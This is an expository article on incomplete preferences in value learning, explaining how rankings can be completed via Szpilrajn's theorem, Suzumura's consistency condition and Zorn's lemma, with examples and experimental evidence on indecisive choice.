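# Completing incomplete preferences for value learning, and what the axiom of choice has to do with it

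## What are incomplete preferences, and why would a value learner want to complete them?

A preference is a comparative judgement in which a person favours one thing over another. Economists and decision theorists usually assume that a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Real preferences are often incomplete. Someone weighing a teaching job against a research job, for example, may neither prefer one nor find them equally good.

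The gaps matter for value learning, the branch of AI research on systems that infer what a person values from choices, comparisons or statements, and then act on what they infer. Many of these systems store the result as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Any two real numbers can be compared, so these systems rank every pair of outcomes, including pairs the person left unranked. Completing a ranking means filling in the missing comparisons without contradicting the existing ones. The Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930, using the axiom of choice, that this is always possible. That axiom of set theory allows picking one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking.

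### A ranking of three outcomes

Suppose a person is choosing among three jobs. Outcome a is a teaching post, b is the same post with a slightly higher salary, and c is a research post. The person prefers b to a but cannot rank c against either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, preference logic usually starts from one relation, weak preference. It is written x ≽ y and means that a person considers x at least as good as y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, holds when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. A tie, x ~ y, holds when both x ≽ y and y ≽ x. When neither holds, x and y are incomparable. Completeness requires that no pair be incomparable.

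A preorder is a ranking that is reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). It may contain ties and unranked pairs. A partial order is a preorder without ties between distinct outcomes. The job ranking is a partial order, since b ≻ a is its only comparison between distinct jobs. A total preorder is a preorder that ranks every pair, and a total order is a total preorder without such ties. A chain is a set of outcomes that are all comparable. In the job ranking, {a, b} is a maximal chain because adding c would introduce an incomparable pair.

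An extension of a preorder is another preorder that keeps every weak and every strict preference of the original and may add more. A completion is an extension that ranks every pair, and a linear extension is a completion without ties. In the example b has to stay above a, which leaves c three places to go. The linear extensions, with the best outcome first, are:

- b, a, c
- b, c, a
- c, b, a

Allowing ties adds two completions, one where c ties with b and one where c ties with a. In all five completions, b is preferred to a, and only the position of c differs.

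*Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) maps every partial order on three outcomes, from the empty ranking at the bottom to the six total orders at the top. Each step up adds one comparison and keeps the earlier ones. The paper uses this map to model a person who gradually works out their own tastes, and under its axioms the process reaches a total order after finitely many steps. A person who has settled on b ≻ a has ruled out three of the six total orders. A value learner that completes the ranking takes the remaining steps for the person.

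### Ties and incomparable pairs

A person who says "I have no preference between a and c" may find the two equally good or be unable to compare them. The small-improvement test distinguishes these cases by improving one option slightly and repeating the question. If a and c were tied, the person would have to prefer the better-paid teaching post b to c. From b ≽ a and a ≽ c it follows that b ≽ c. If c ≽ b also held, then a ≽ c ≽ b would give a ≽ b, which contradicts b ≻ a. But the person in the example still cannot rank b against c, so a and c were not tied.

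The argument assumes that ties are transitive, but ties as people experience them are not always transitive. A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. A drinker might taste the difference between 0 and 100 grains but be unable to tell 50 from either. This looks like incomparability on the test, but it happens because the drinker can't taste small differences. The test is more convincing when the options differ in kind, as the two jobs do, or when an experimenter has separately checked whether the person is failing to notice small differences.

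Genuine ties are probably common, so a learner cannot treat every "no preference" as a gap. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory subjects pick one or more items from each of 50 menus of gift-card pairs. Anyone who picked everything on a menu could receive any item on it at random, which discouraged subjects from doing so unless they liked the items equally. The choices of 100 subjects came close to maximising a utility function, and 83% of those subjects had at least one tie. The design assumes that subjects can compare the items, so some apparent ties could be incomparable pairs.

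### Missing data and missing preferences

A learner's record can also be incomplete because the learner has not yet seen a preference the person has, such as a firm view about a and c. Further questions or observations can supply this missing data. If the person has no view about a and c, there is nothing to observe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies incompleteness more finely, by how it could be resolved. Incompleteness is uniquely resolvable if the person already has a complete ranking that observation, introspection or inference would uncover. It is multiply resolvable if the person could settle it in several ways and nothing yet determines which. It is irresolvable, typically, when the options differ in ways the person cannot compare on a common scale, as in the entry's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant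 panda. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) adopts the economist Amartya Sen's terms, calling incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from unresolved conflicts of value.

If a person has a preference that the learner has not observed, only one completion is correct, and more data can correct a bad guess. If the person has no such preference, no answer about c is correct in that sense, and any completion the learner chooses adds a preference the person never held.

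Asking the person to pick does not reveal which case applies. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that an indecisive person who must choose between two options will still choose one, and that a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice. So a single forced choice between a and c produces a data point that looks like a preference whether or not the person has one.

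### What completeness gives a learner

An optimiser needs something to maximise. If it has a utility function and must choose between b and c, it takes the option with the higher utility. If it has only the partial order, which ranks neither option above the other, it needs some further rule before it can act. The standard method for evaluating actions under uncertainty also requires utilities. For an action that leads to c with probability one half, it multiplies the utility of c by one half.

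Any number assigned to c ranks it against both a and b. If u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1, then u(c) = 2 gives the order c, b, a; u(c) = 0.5 gives b, c, a; and u(c) = −1 gives b, a, c. Assigning the number completes the ranking even if the designer never thought about completion. Reward models used in training language models also complete rankings this way, because they output one number per answer.

Some decisions do not require complete preferences. A person choosing among five objects who knows that one is better than the rest does not need to rank the other four. Gaps cause trouble only when no available option is at least as good as every other, but a system that acts in many situations for many people will probably face such cases often.

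In 2018 Gordon Worley, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values), tried to state formally what it would mean for an AI to share a human's values. The utility scales of two agents have no common unit, so Worley compared only the orderings. Let H be the human, A the AI, and X the set of choices. On the first statement, A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X,

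U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Worley thought it too strong to assume that humans have utility functions at all, and so restated the condition for orderings:

x ≼_H y implies x ≼_A y.

This means that whenever the human weakly prefers one option to another, the AI does too. For the three jobs, the AI must rank b at least as high as a, but the condition doesn't determine where it ranks c.

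An AI that is indifferent between all outcomes, with U_A equal to zero everywhere, satisfies both conditions. U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) is then true for every pair, so the implication holds whatever the human wants. This AI counts as aligned but is useless, since it would deliver the worse-paid teaching post as readily as the better-paid one. Adding a second clause fixes this: x ≺_H y implies x ≺_A y. If the AI's ranking is a preorder, the two clauses together make it an extension of the human's, and if it also ranks every pair, it is a completion. This is why the definition of an extension mentions strict preferences separately.

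The repaired condition also limits the AI's choices to incomparable pairs. If the human finds x and y equally good, the weak clause applies in both directions, so the AI must treat them as equal too. (Worley's informal version was looser, and let the AI prefer either one where the human has no preference.) If the human's ranking is complete, the AI must use that same ranking. How much the choice of completion matters therefore depends on how many incomparable pairs people have.

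### Evidence that people's preferences are incomplete

Forced choices cannot reveal that a subject's preferences are incomplete, so experimenters have let subjects decline to choose and observed who does. Most of these experiments include a version of the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better or adds a small penalty for declining. A subject who is merely indifferent should then stop declining.

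In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked subjects to choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Subjects attended two sessions. In the first, they could commit to an option for a small bonus or postpone the choice to the second. Those who postponed were counted as indecisive. Measured indecisiveness was significantly above zero, and Danan reports that it stayed stable across lotteries of different riskiness. This interpretation assumes that people postpone only when they cannot compare the options. Someone who expects their tastes to change might also give up the bonus to keep both options open.

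In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) had subjects make 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with €15 for drawing their chosen colour. Urn A had a known mix, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Urn B had the same unknown mix throughout. Subjects could pick an urn or tick "indifferent", which left the pick to a fair random device. In standard models with complete preferences, the bet on urn B has one fixed value that at most one mix in urn A can match, so subjects should tick "indifferent" at most once. Of the 35 subjects analysed, 48% ticked it at least twice. The sample is small because Cettolin and Riedl dropped 20 of their 55 subjects for choosing plainly inferior options at the ends of the list, though they report similar results with everyone included. In a control experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced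 urn B, and 90% of subjects ticked "indifferent" no more than once. Carelessness or failure to notice small differences is therefore unlikely to explain the repeated ticks in the main experiment.

However, some people may simply like to randomise. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a further experiment that separated this motive from incomplete preferences. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, it tested whether subjects would pay a small amount for the random device. About half of the subjects with the odd pattern behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third behaved as if they valued randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. Roughly half of all participants showed the pattern, so about a quarter were clear cases of incompleteness.

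Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) applied a stricter test in *Difficult Decisions*. Subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could state a range of winning chances that they considered equivalent to each bet. Many choices fitted ordinary expected-utility theory, but a good number of the rest were also incompatible with a very broad class of complete preferences, including ones that favour randomising. Everyone in this experiment wanted the money, so the gaps in their preferences came from imprecise beliefs about the shapes, as they did with the urns. Neither result is much evidence about whether people can rank outcomes whose features they know.

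The headset experiments of Costa-Gomes and colleagues come closer to that. Subjects were shown five headsets, similar in price but different in features, in all 26 possible menus of two or more. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", at a possible cost of £1 in one experiment and 50p in a second. About 35% of the second group deferred at least once, typically on around 12 menus. For 81% of these deferrers, the best fit was a model in which a person with incomplete preferences chooses only when one headset beats all the others on the menu. The comparison is somewhat biased towards incompleteness, because the competing model, utility maximisation, never predicts a deferral.

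The study also found that 57% of subjects who had to choose made fully consistent choices, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Part of this gap arises because people who choose less often have fewer chances to contradict themselves, and a measure that corrects for this shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4. But the gap was concentrated among subjects who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire, as we would expect if incomplete preferences contributed to it. Of these subjects, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when they could defer, while the figures for decisive subjects were 70% and 72%. Forced subjects also became more consistent as the session went on, although they received no new information about the headsets, so some of them may have been forming preferences as they answered.

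## Can every incomplete ranking be completed?

Every incomplete ranking can be completed. Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every partial order has a linear extension, however many outcomes it covers. Stefan Banach, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Alfred Tarski had already found proofs but not published them.

People's rankings can contain ties, so a value learner needs the corresponding result for preorders: every preorder has a completion. According to Andrikopoulos (2009), in *Szpilrajn-type theorems in economics*, Kenneth Arrow stated this version without a proof, and Bengt Hansson later derived it from Szpilrajn's theorem. To derive it, we group the outcomes that tie with one another. Ties in a preorder are transitive, so each outcome belongs to exactly one group, and if one member of a group is better than some outcome z, so are all the others. The groups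 therefore form a partial order, which has a linear extension by Szpilrajn's theorem. Giving each outcome the position of its group completes the original preorder without adding any ties.

Szpilrajn's proof starts by ranking a single incomparable pair. Repeating that step completes any finite ranking, but sets too large to list need a further argument using maximal chains and the axiom of choice.

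### Ranking one incomparable pair

Suppose x and y are incomparable and we want to put y above x. Adding only that comparison can break transitivity. If c goes above b in the ranking of three jobs, for example, it must also go above a, because b ≻ a. The solution is to rank everything at or above y over everything at or below x. The new relation ≽′ is defined as follows:

u ≽′ v if u ≽ v, or if both u ≽ y and x ≽ v.

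We call a comparison old if it holds in the original preorder and new if it holds only in ≽′. The relation ≽′ is reflexive because it keeps every old comparison. To check that it is transitive, suppose u ≽′ v and v ≽′ w.

- If both comparisons are old, then u ≽ w, because the original preorder is transitive.
- If only v ≽′ w is new, then u ≽ v ≽ y and x ≽ w, so u ≽′ w.
- If only u ≽′ v is new, then u ≽ y and x ≽ v ≽ w, so u ≽′ w.
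- Both cannot be new, because then x ≽ v ≽ y, and x and y are incomparable.

The new relation must also keep every strict preference. Suppose u ≻ v in the original relation and the construction adds v ≽′ u. Then v ≽ y and x ≽ u, so x ≽ u ≽ v ≽ y. This again gives x ≽ y, which contradicts the incomparability of x and y. So the construction creates no cycle containing a strict preference. The same reasoning with u ≽ v in place of u ≻ v rules out new ties, so y ends up strictly above x and a partial order remains a partial order.

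Border (2012) constructs the same relation differently in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*. He adds the single pair, then takes the transitive closure by adding every comparison that follows from a sequence of existing ones. Any sequence that reversed a strict preference would have to use the new pair, and the rest of the sequence would then imply that x ≽ y.

The proof uses only the fact that x ≽ y fails. Since y ≽ x also fails, the same proof with x and y exchanged shows that x could have been placed above y. The two could also have been tied.

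In the job ranking, putting c above b also puts it above a, which completes the ranking as c, b, a. Putting c above a instead adds only that comparison, so b and c remain incomparable until another step ranks them.

Two comparisons can each be consistent with a ranking but contradict it when added together. The job ranking leaves both a ≻ c and c ≻ b open, but adding both would put a above b, which the ranking rules out. A learner that fills each gap independently, for instance by flipping a coin for every unranked pair, can therefore create a cycle. To avoid this, it has to work out the consequences of each added comparison before adding the next.

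A designer has more freedom with outcomes when no two of them are comparable. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, quotes a lemma of Arrow's that if no two members of a set Y are comparable, then for any total preorder on Y, the whole ranking has a completion that agrees with that preorder on Y. A designer could therefore rank such a set by cost, by date or by any other rule that produces a transitive ranking, without contradicting the person's preferences.

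### An algorithm for finite sets

With finitely many outcomes, a learner can build a linear extension by repeatedly removing an outcome that has no remaining outcome below it and ranking it above those already removed.

Add two jobs to the earlier three: d is the research post c with a higher salary, and e is an office job. The person reports four preferences:

- b ≻ a
- a ≻ e
- d ≻ c
- d ≻ a

Transitivity adds b ≻ e and d ≻ e. Four pairs remain incomparable: a and c, b and c, c and e, and b and d.

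At the start, c and e have nothing below them. Suppose the learner removes e, which becomes the worst outcome. Now a and c have nothing below them. The learner removes c, then a, then d, then b. The resulting ranking, from best to worst, is b, d, a, c, e.

A finite partial order always contains an outcome with nothing below it. A path that keeps moving to a strictly worse outcome can never return to an earlier one, since by transitivity that outcome would be strictly worse than itself. In a finite set the path must therefore end, and it ends at an outcome with nothing below it. The algorithm also respects every strict preference, because if u ≻ v, the learner cannot remove u while v is still present, so v ends up lower. If the ranking contains ties, the learner removes a whole group of tied outcomes at once.

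The learner often has several outcomes to choose from, and its choices determine the resulting ranking. In *Completions for Space of Preferences*, Rozen removes outcomes from the top instead and follows every possible sequence of removals, which produces all the linear extensions. One of his examples has six outcomes and nine linear extensions.

Lahiri (2002), in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura’s Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*, avoids these choices by removing every top outcome at the same time. Each layer becomes a tie, and better layers get higher numbers. For the five jobs, the layers are {b, d}, {a, c} and {e}. Removing layers from the bottom is just as natural, but it gives {b, d}, {a} and {c, e}. The research post c ties with the teaching post under one rule and with the office job under the other, though the person's preferences support neither tie.

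### An algorithm for an endless list

Removing outcomes from the bottom can fail in an infinite set, because there may be no bottom. In an endless series of jobs, each slightly worse than the one before, every job has another below it. But if the set is countable, meaning that its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, the learner can insert outcomes into the ranking one at a time.

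One outcome beats another if the person strictly prefers it, and we assume for now that there are no ties. The learner places each new outcome just above the highest outcome already placed that it beats, or at the bottom if it beats none.

To see why this works, suppose the order so far respects the person's preferences. Let n be the new outcome and h the highest outcome already placed that n beats. The learner puts n immediately above h. Anything else that n beats is below h, so it is also below n. If an outcome m already placed beats n, then by transitivity m also beats h, so m was already above h and is now above n. If n beats nothing placed so far, it goes to the bottom, below everything that beats it.

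Here is the algorithm applied to the five jobs, listed in the order c, e, b, a, d:

| New outcome | Outcomes already placed that it beats | Ranking so far, best first |
|---|---|---|
| c | none | c |
| e | none | c, e |
| b | e | c, b, e |
| a | e | c, b, a, e |
| d | c, a, e | d, c, b, a, e |

The third row depends on a comparison the person never reported. The reports were b ≻ a and a ≻ e, and b ≻ e follows from them by transitivity. A learner that used only the reports would find no report that b beats c or e, so it would put b at the bottom, giving c, e, b. It would then place a just above e, giving c, a, e, b, which contradicts the report b ≻ a. To avoid this, the learner has to take the transitive closure of the reports before it starts.

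Inserting an outcome never changes the order of the earlier ones, so the order of any two outcomes is final once both have been inserted. For the tenth and the five-hundredth, that happens after 500 steps. Together, these comparisons form a linear extension of the whole infinite ranking. A failure of transitivity would involve only three outcomes, and a reversed preference only two, so either would already have appeared at some finite stage.

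The final ranking depends on the order of the list. If the learner goes through the same jobs alphabetically, it gets b, d, a, c, e, and c falls from second place to fourth. The algorithm puts each new outcome as low as the preferences allow, so outcomes early in the list tend to rank higher.

Petri (2017), in *A “three-sentence proof” of Hansson’s theorem*, uses a different rule, which also handles ties. Each outcome i in the list supplies a test, and an outcome passes if it is at least as good as i. Then x ≽ y holds exactly when x passes every test that y passes:

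- If x ≽ y and y passes the test for i, then x ≽ y ≽ i, so x passes too.
- If x passes every test that y passes, then x passes the test for y itself, because y does. So x ≽ y.

Of any two outcomes, the one that passes the first test on which they differ ranks higher. A dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter at which they differ. If the list begins with a, then b ranks above c, because b is at least as good as a and c is not. Outcomes that get the same result on every test were tied in the original ranking, and they stay tied. Petri points out that a finite or countable list already supplies an order for the tests. For larger sets, he gets a suitable order from the well-ordering theorem, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice.

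### Data that contain cycles

So far the starting point has been a preorder, but a learner's records may not be transitive and may even contradict one another. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that data have a completion, meaning here a total preorder that keeps every recorded weak and strict comparison, exactly when no cycle contains a strict preference. That is, whenever a sequence of recorded comparisons x ≽ … ≽ y leads from x to y, the data do not also contain y ≻ x. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, call this property consistency.

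The condition is necessary because a completion keeps every step from x to y, so by transitivity it has x ≽ y and cannot also have y ≻ x. It is also sufficient. The transitive closure of the data, with each outcome also ranked at least as good as itself, is a preorder. Consistency ensures that the added comparisons do not reverse or weaken any strict preference, so this preorder extends the data. Since every preorder has a completion, the data have one too.

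For example, suppose the person makes the four reports about the five jobs and adds that c and e are equally good. These data are not transitive, since they include a ≻ e and e ~ c but no comparison of a with c. But they are consistent, and the closure adds a ≻ c and b ≻ c along with the two comparisons found earlier, leaving only b and d incomparable.

In *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, Zeller and Stevens (2025) verified these results in Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. Their proofs cover the one-pair step, the theorem for preorders, Szpilrajn's theorem and Suzumura's condition. They also found that Bossert and Suzumura were wrong to describe a related theorem as a generalisation of Szpilrajn's, because that theorem allows a completion to contain new ties and so does not guarantee a linear extension.

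Inconsistent data can come from misreading what a person says. Someone who prefers b to a but cannot rank c against either might say "no preference" when asked about c, and a learner might record this as two ties, a ~ c and b ~ c. These data have no completion, because a ≽ c and c ≽ b imply a ≽ b by transitivity, which contradicts b ≻ a. If the learner had recorded both pairs as unranked, it would have had the original job ranking.

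A learner can also go wrong by treating missing information as a strict preference. Suppose a person says that p is at least as good as q, q at least as good as r, and r at least as good as p. A three-way tie fits all three statements. But if nobody asked about the reverse comparisons, they are missing from the data, so the learner counts each statement as a strict preference and the data fail the test.

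Checking three outcomes at a time can miss an inconsistency. Andrikopoulos gives an example where every sequence of two comparisons passes the test but a cycle of four outcomes contains strict preferences. This can happen only when some pairs are unranked. Bossert and Suzumura prove that if the data rank every pair and every outcome against itself, consistency is the same as transitivity, which can be checked three outcomes at a time. With incomplete data, the learner has to check, for each strict preference y ≻ x, whether any sequence of recorded comparisons leads from x back to y.

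When the data fail, the learner has to give something up. It can merge the cycle into a tie, which keeps every weak comparison but loses the strict ones within the cycle. For the misread job data, this means treating a, b and c as equally good and losing the preference for the higher salary. Alternatively, it can discard a comparison:

- Discarding a ~ c leaves b ≻ a and b ~ c, so b and c tie above a.
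- Discarding b ~ c leaves b ≻ a and a ~ c, so b is above a tie between a and c.
- Discarding b ≻ a leaves the two ties, which make all three jobs equal.

In this case the learner should discard both ties, because the preference for the better-paid version of the same job is hard to doubt, and the small-improvement test suggests that the two pairs are incomparable rather than tied.

Some cycles contain no such clue. Bossert and Suzumura repeat an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a Mr Jones prefers property A to B, B to C, and C to A. He could form these preferences by comparing each pair on cost, space and location and preferring the property that is better on more of them. If he acts on these preferences, he will pay a small premium to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A, leaving him with the original property and less money.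 Discarding any one preference would remove the cycle, but the top property would depend on which one was discarded. A learner that knows only these comparisons has no reason to favour one property, so treating all three as tied is more defensible than discarding a preference.

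## What do maximal chains contribute?

Both algorithms above take the outcomes one at a time, so they need a list of them. Some sets can't be listed. For example, if an outcome is the number of hours a person works each week, and any real number from 0 to 60 is possible, every list leaves some outcomes out. For these sets, the standard proof of Szpilrajn's theorem uses chains of whole rankings instead of taking single outcomes. A maximal chain of rankings produces a completion, which a maximal chain of outcomes usually doesn't do.

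### Chains of outcomes

Suppose a person is considering four teaching posts, t₁ to t₄, and three research posts, r₁ to r₃. Within each group the posts differ only in salary, and the person prefers higher pay:

- t₄ ≻ t₃ ≻ t₂ ≻ t₁
- r₃ ≻ r₂ ≻ r₁

The person cannot rank any teaching post against any research post.

This ranking has exactly two maximal chains, the teaching posts and the research posts. Adding a research post to the teaching posts would introduce four incomparable pairs. A chain is maximal if no other post can be added while keeping it a chain, even if it isn't the longest, so the research posts form a maximal chain although there are fewer of them.

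Of the 21 pairs of posts, the teaching chain ranks six and the research chain ranks three. Neither chain ranks the other 12, which each combine a teaching post with a research post. Combining the two chains only recovers the original ranking. A maximal chain is therefore a fully ranked part of the set, and a learner that stopped there could not choose between t₄ and r₃.

Chains of outcomes do help measure how incomplete a ranking is. The width of a partial order is the size of its largest set of mutually incomparable outcomes. Brualdi, Jung and Trotter (1994), in *On the poset of all posets on n elements*, cite Robert Dilworth's theorem that the width equals the smallest number of chains that together include every outcome exactly once. The seven posts have width 2, whereas a total order has width 1 and seven posts with no comparisons would have width 7.

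### Chains of rankings

A set of extensions of the person's ranking is a chain if, for any two members, one extends the other. The union of a chain contains every comparison that appears in at least one member.

If the rankings do not form a chain, their union can contain contradictions. Two linear extensions of the three-job ranking are b, a, c and c, b, a. Neither extends the other, and their union contains the cycle b ≽ a ≽ c ≽ b, although the person strictly prefers b to a.

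This cannot happen with a chain. Let U be the union of a chain of rankings.

- **U is transitive.** If U contains x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then some ranking R in the chain contains x ≽ y and some ranking S contains y ≽ z. One of them extends the other, so it contains both comparisons. Since it is transitive, it also contains x ≽ z, and so does U.
- **U has no cycle containing a strict preference.** Suppose it had one, with x ≻ y as the strict preference. The cycle has finitely many comparisons, so finitely many rankings in the chain supply them all. One of these rankings extends the others and so contains the whole cycle, including x ≻ y. Following the rest of the cycle from y back to x gives y ≽ x by transitivity, which contradicts x ≻ y.

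U is also reflexive, so it is a preorder that extends every ranking in the chain. If all those rankings are partial orders, U is one too, because any tie in U between two distinct outcomes would already appear in one of the rankings.

Now suppose the chain is maximal. If U left x and y incomparable, the one-pair step would extend U to a ranking U′ that compares x and y. U′ would extend every ranking in the chain but would not be in the chain itself, since no ranking in the chain compares x and y. Adding U′ would then give a larger chain, contradicting maximality. So U ranks every pair and is a completion of the person's ranking.

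Adding comparisons forever is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., the person starts with no comparisons, and each step ranks one more even-numbered outcome against the earlier even-numbered ones. This gives an infinite chain of rankings, but its union leaves all the odd-numbered outcomes unranked. The insertion algorithm avoids the problem because its list includes every outcome, so each one is eventually inserted. Without a list, the proof needs some other guarantee that a maximal chain exists.

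### The Hausdorff maximal principle and Zorn's lemma

The Hausdorff maximal principle states that in any partially ordered set, every chain lies inside a maximal chain. Here the set consists of the extensions of the person's ranking, and the starting chain contains only that ranking. The principle gives a maximal chain of rankings, whose union is the completion.

Many textbooks use Zorn's lemma instead. In the form given by nLab's *Zorn's lemma*, a preordered set has a maximal element if every chain in it has an upper bound. An upper bound is a member of the set that is at or above everything in the chain, and a maximal element has nothing strictly above it. Kuratowski published the result in 1922, and Max Zorn did so independently in 1935.

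One ranking is above another when it extends the other. The union of a nonempty chain is an upper bound for it, and the person's own ranking is an upper bound for the empty chain. Zorn's lemma therefore gives an extension of the person's ranking that cannot be extended further. This extension has no incomparable pairs, because the one-pair step could otherwise extend it.

The Hausdorff maximal principle and Zorn's lemma imply each other. If a maximal chain has an upper bound, that bound is a maximal element, because anything strictly above it could be added to make a larger chain. Conversely, applying Zorn's lemma to the set of chains, ordered by inclusion, gives a maximal chain.

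The proof of Zorn's lemma uses the axiom of choice. The version on nLab supposes that there is no maximal element, so every chain has an element strictly above all its members. For each well-ordered chain (one in which every non-empty subset has a lowest member), the axiom lets us pick one such element. We then consider the chains in which each member is the element picked for the members below it. Of any two such chains, one continues the other, so the union of all these chains is the longest. But adding the element picked for that union gives a longer one, which is a contradiction.

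When the elements are rankings, each pick determines which comparisons to add next and in which direction. A finite set or a list provides a rule for making these decisions. Otherwise the proof relies on the axiom of choice, although Szpilrajn's theorem does not need the axiom's full strength.

The proof also requires extensions to preserve strict preferences. *Maximal chains of preorders* (1977) orders preorders by inclusion alone, so the largest preorder ties all options, and Zorn's lemma could yield this ranking, which is the one Worley's indifferent AI has.

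### A person who learns one comparison at a time

Abul Naga and Papi interpret a maximal chain of rankings on a finite set as the history of a person discovering their own tastes. The person learns in stages, for example by attending a lecture or becoming aware of a social norm. To set ties aside, the model keeps one outcome from each tied group. In the paper's example, a conductor is indifferent between any two players of the same instrument but cannot yet rank cellists, violinists and flautists against one another. The model therefore keeps one cellist, one violinist and one flautist.

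The model has four axioms:

1. At every stage, the person's ranking is a partial order.
2. At stage 0, the person cannot compare any two outcomes.
3. If the person prefers x to y at one stage, they still prefer x to y at the next.
4. As long as some pairs are incomparable, each new stage reduces their number by exactly one.

The main theorem is that a sequence of rankings, from no comparisons to a total order, satisfies these axioms exactly when it is a maximal chain in the set of all partial orders on the outcomes.

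A sequence satisfying the axioms is a maximal chain, since each ranking extends the last and no ranking fits between two that differ by one comparison. For the converse, Brualdi and colleagues show that a maximal chain never adds more than one comparison at a time. Suppose S extends R by at least two comparisons. Call x and y neighbours in S if x ≻ y and no outcome lies between them. Some pair of neighbours in S must be unranked in R, because otherwise R would contain all of S by transitivity. Removing only that comparison from S leaves a partial order, since no other comparisons imply it. This new ranking lies strictly between R and S, so R and S cannot be consecutive in a maximal chain.

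With n outcomes there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so every path takes that many steps. There are n! possible endpoints, because any of the n outcomes can come first, any of the remaining n−1 second, and so on. Three outcomes give 3 steps and 6 endpoints, while ten outcomes give 45 steps and 3,628,800 endpoints.

Three outcomes have 19 partial orders: one with no comparisons, and six each with one, two and three comparisons. Here is one path through them for the three jobs, with better jobs higher up:

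```
Stage 0       Stage 1       Stage 2       Stage 3

b
                 b           b   c           |
a   b   c        |   c        \ /            c
                 a             a             |

a
```

The person first learns that b is better than a, then that c is better than a, and finally that b is better than c. There are 24 such paths, with four leading to each total order.

At stage 1, the person could not have added c ≻ b next, because that would also put c above a, and axiom 4 forbids adding two comparisons at once. The person could have added only c ≻ a or b ≻ c.

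This restriction is artificial, because one judgement often settles several pairs. A person can sort ten outcomes by inserting them into a ranking one at a time, comparing each new outcome with the middle of the ranking, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 25 judgements, and the rest of the 45 comparisons follow by transitivity. Abul Naga and Papi consider a looser axiom that allows a stage to add several comparisons or none. The rankings still form a chain, but it may not be maximal, and the person may never reach a complete ranking.

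Suppose the person chooses from a menu only when one option beats all the others, and otherwise defers. At stage 2 of the path above, a learner would see the person choose b over a and c over a, but defer whenever both b and c were available. By stage 3 the person would never defer. More generally, once the person can choose from a menu, they never defer on that menu again.

Combining choices from different stages can also create apparent contradictions. Suppose the person, instead of deferring, accepts any option that no other available option beats. They would accept either b or c if offered all three jobs at stage 2, but only b if offered just b and c at stage 3. If a learner ignored the timing, the person would seem to both accept and reject c when b was available, even though they never reversed a preference.

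### Different paths and changes of mind

Axiom 4 assumes that people's preferences eventually become complete, so the theorem is not evidence that they do. Abul Naga and Papi suggest that this assumption could describe a person for whom learning another comparison is always worthwhile. But people have little reason to compare options they will never have to choose between, and some conflicts of value may be impossible to resolve.

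The axioms also don't determine which path a person will take. The paper suggests adding costs for particular comparisons, or treating all total orders as equally likely at first and ruling some out as the person learns. Even assumptions that seem neutral can give different predictions. Once the person has learned b ≻ a, the equal-probability assumption gives each of the three remaining total orders a probability of one third. If the person instead takes each permitted next step with equal probability, the ranking b, c, a has probability one half because two paths lead to it, while the other two rankings have one path and probability one quarter each. A value learner would need further evidence about the person to predict the final ranking.

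Axiom 3 is probably too strong as well, because people change their minds. Abul Naga and Papi acknowledge that maximal chains would not describe a person who reverses a preference.

An older model allows people to retract comparisons. In *Stochastic Evolution of Rationality* (Falmagne and Doignon, 1997), a person starts with no preferences and receives pieces of information at random times. Each piece can add or remove one comparison, as long as the result is still a permitted kind of ranking, such as a partial order. These steps can turn any partial order into any other, and the number of steps needed is the number of comparisons on which the two differ.

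Falmagne, Hsu and colleagues (2008), in *Stochastic applications of media theory*, derive how likely each ranking is in the long run. Suppose that, for every comparison, information that would add it is r times as likely as information that would remove it. Their formula then makes a ranking r times as likely for each comparison it contains. With three outcomes, the probability that the person has a total order is

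6r³ / (1 + 6r + 6r² + 6r³).

This is about 32% when r = 1, 56% when r = 2 and 90% when r = 10. It never reaches 100%, so even occasional retractions prevent preferences from settling permanently. A learner that recorded a complete ranking could later find gaps in it.

Falmagne and colleagues applied the model to a survey of 2,032 people who rated George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and Ross Perot from 0 to 100 before and after the 1992 US presidential election. The model fitted acceptably, but one that allowed ties and no incomparable pairs fitted better. Both fitted much better when they allowed for voters who stopped paying attention to the campaign. The survey is weak evidence about incompleteness, because numerical ratings always rank every pair, and about retraction, because the paper doesn't report how well a model in which people only add comparisons would fit.

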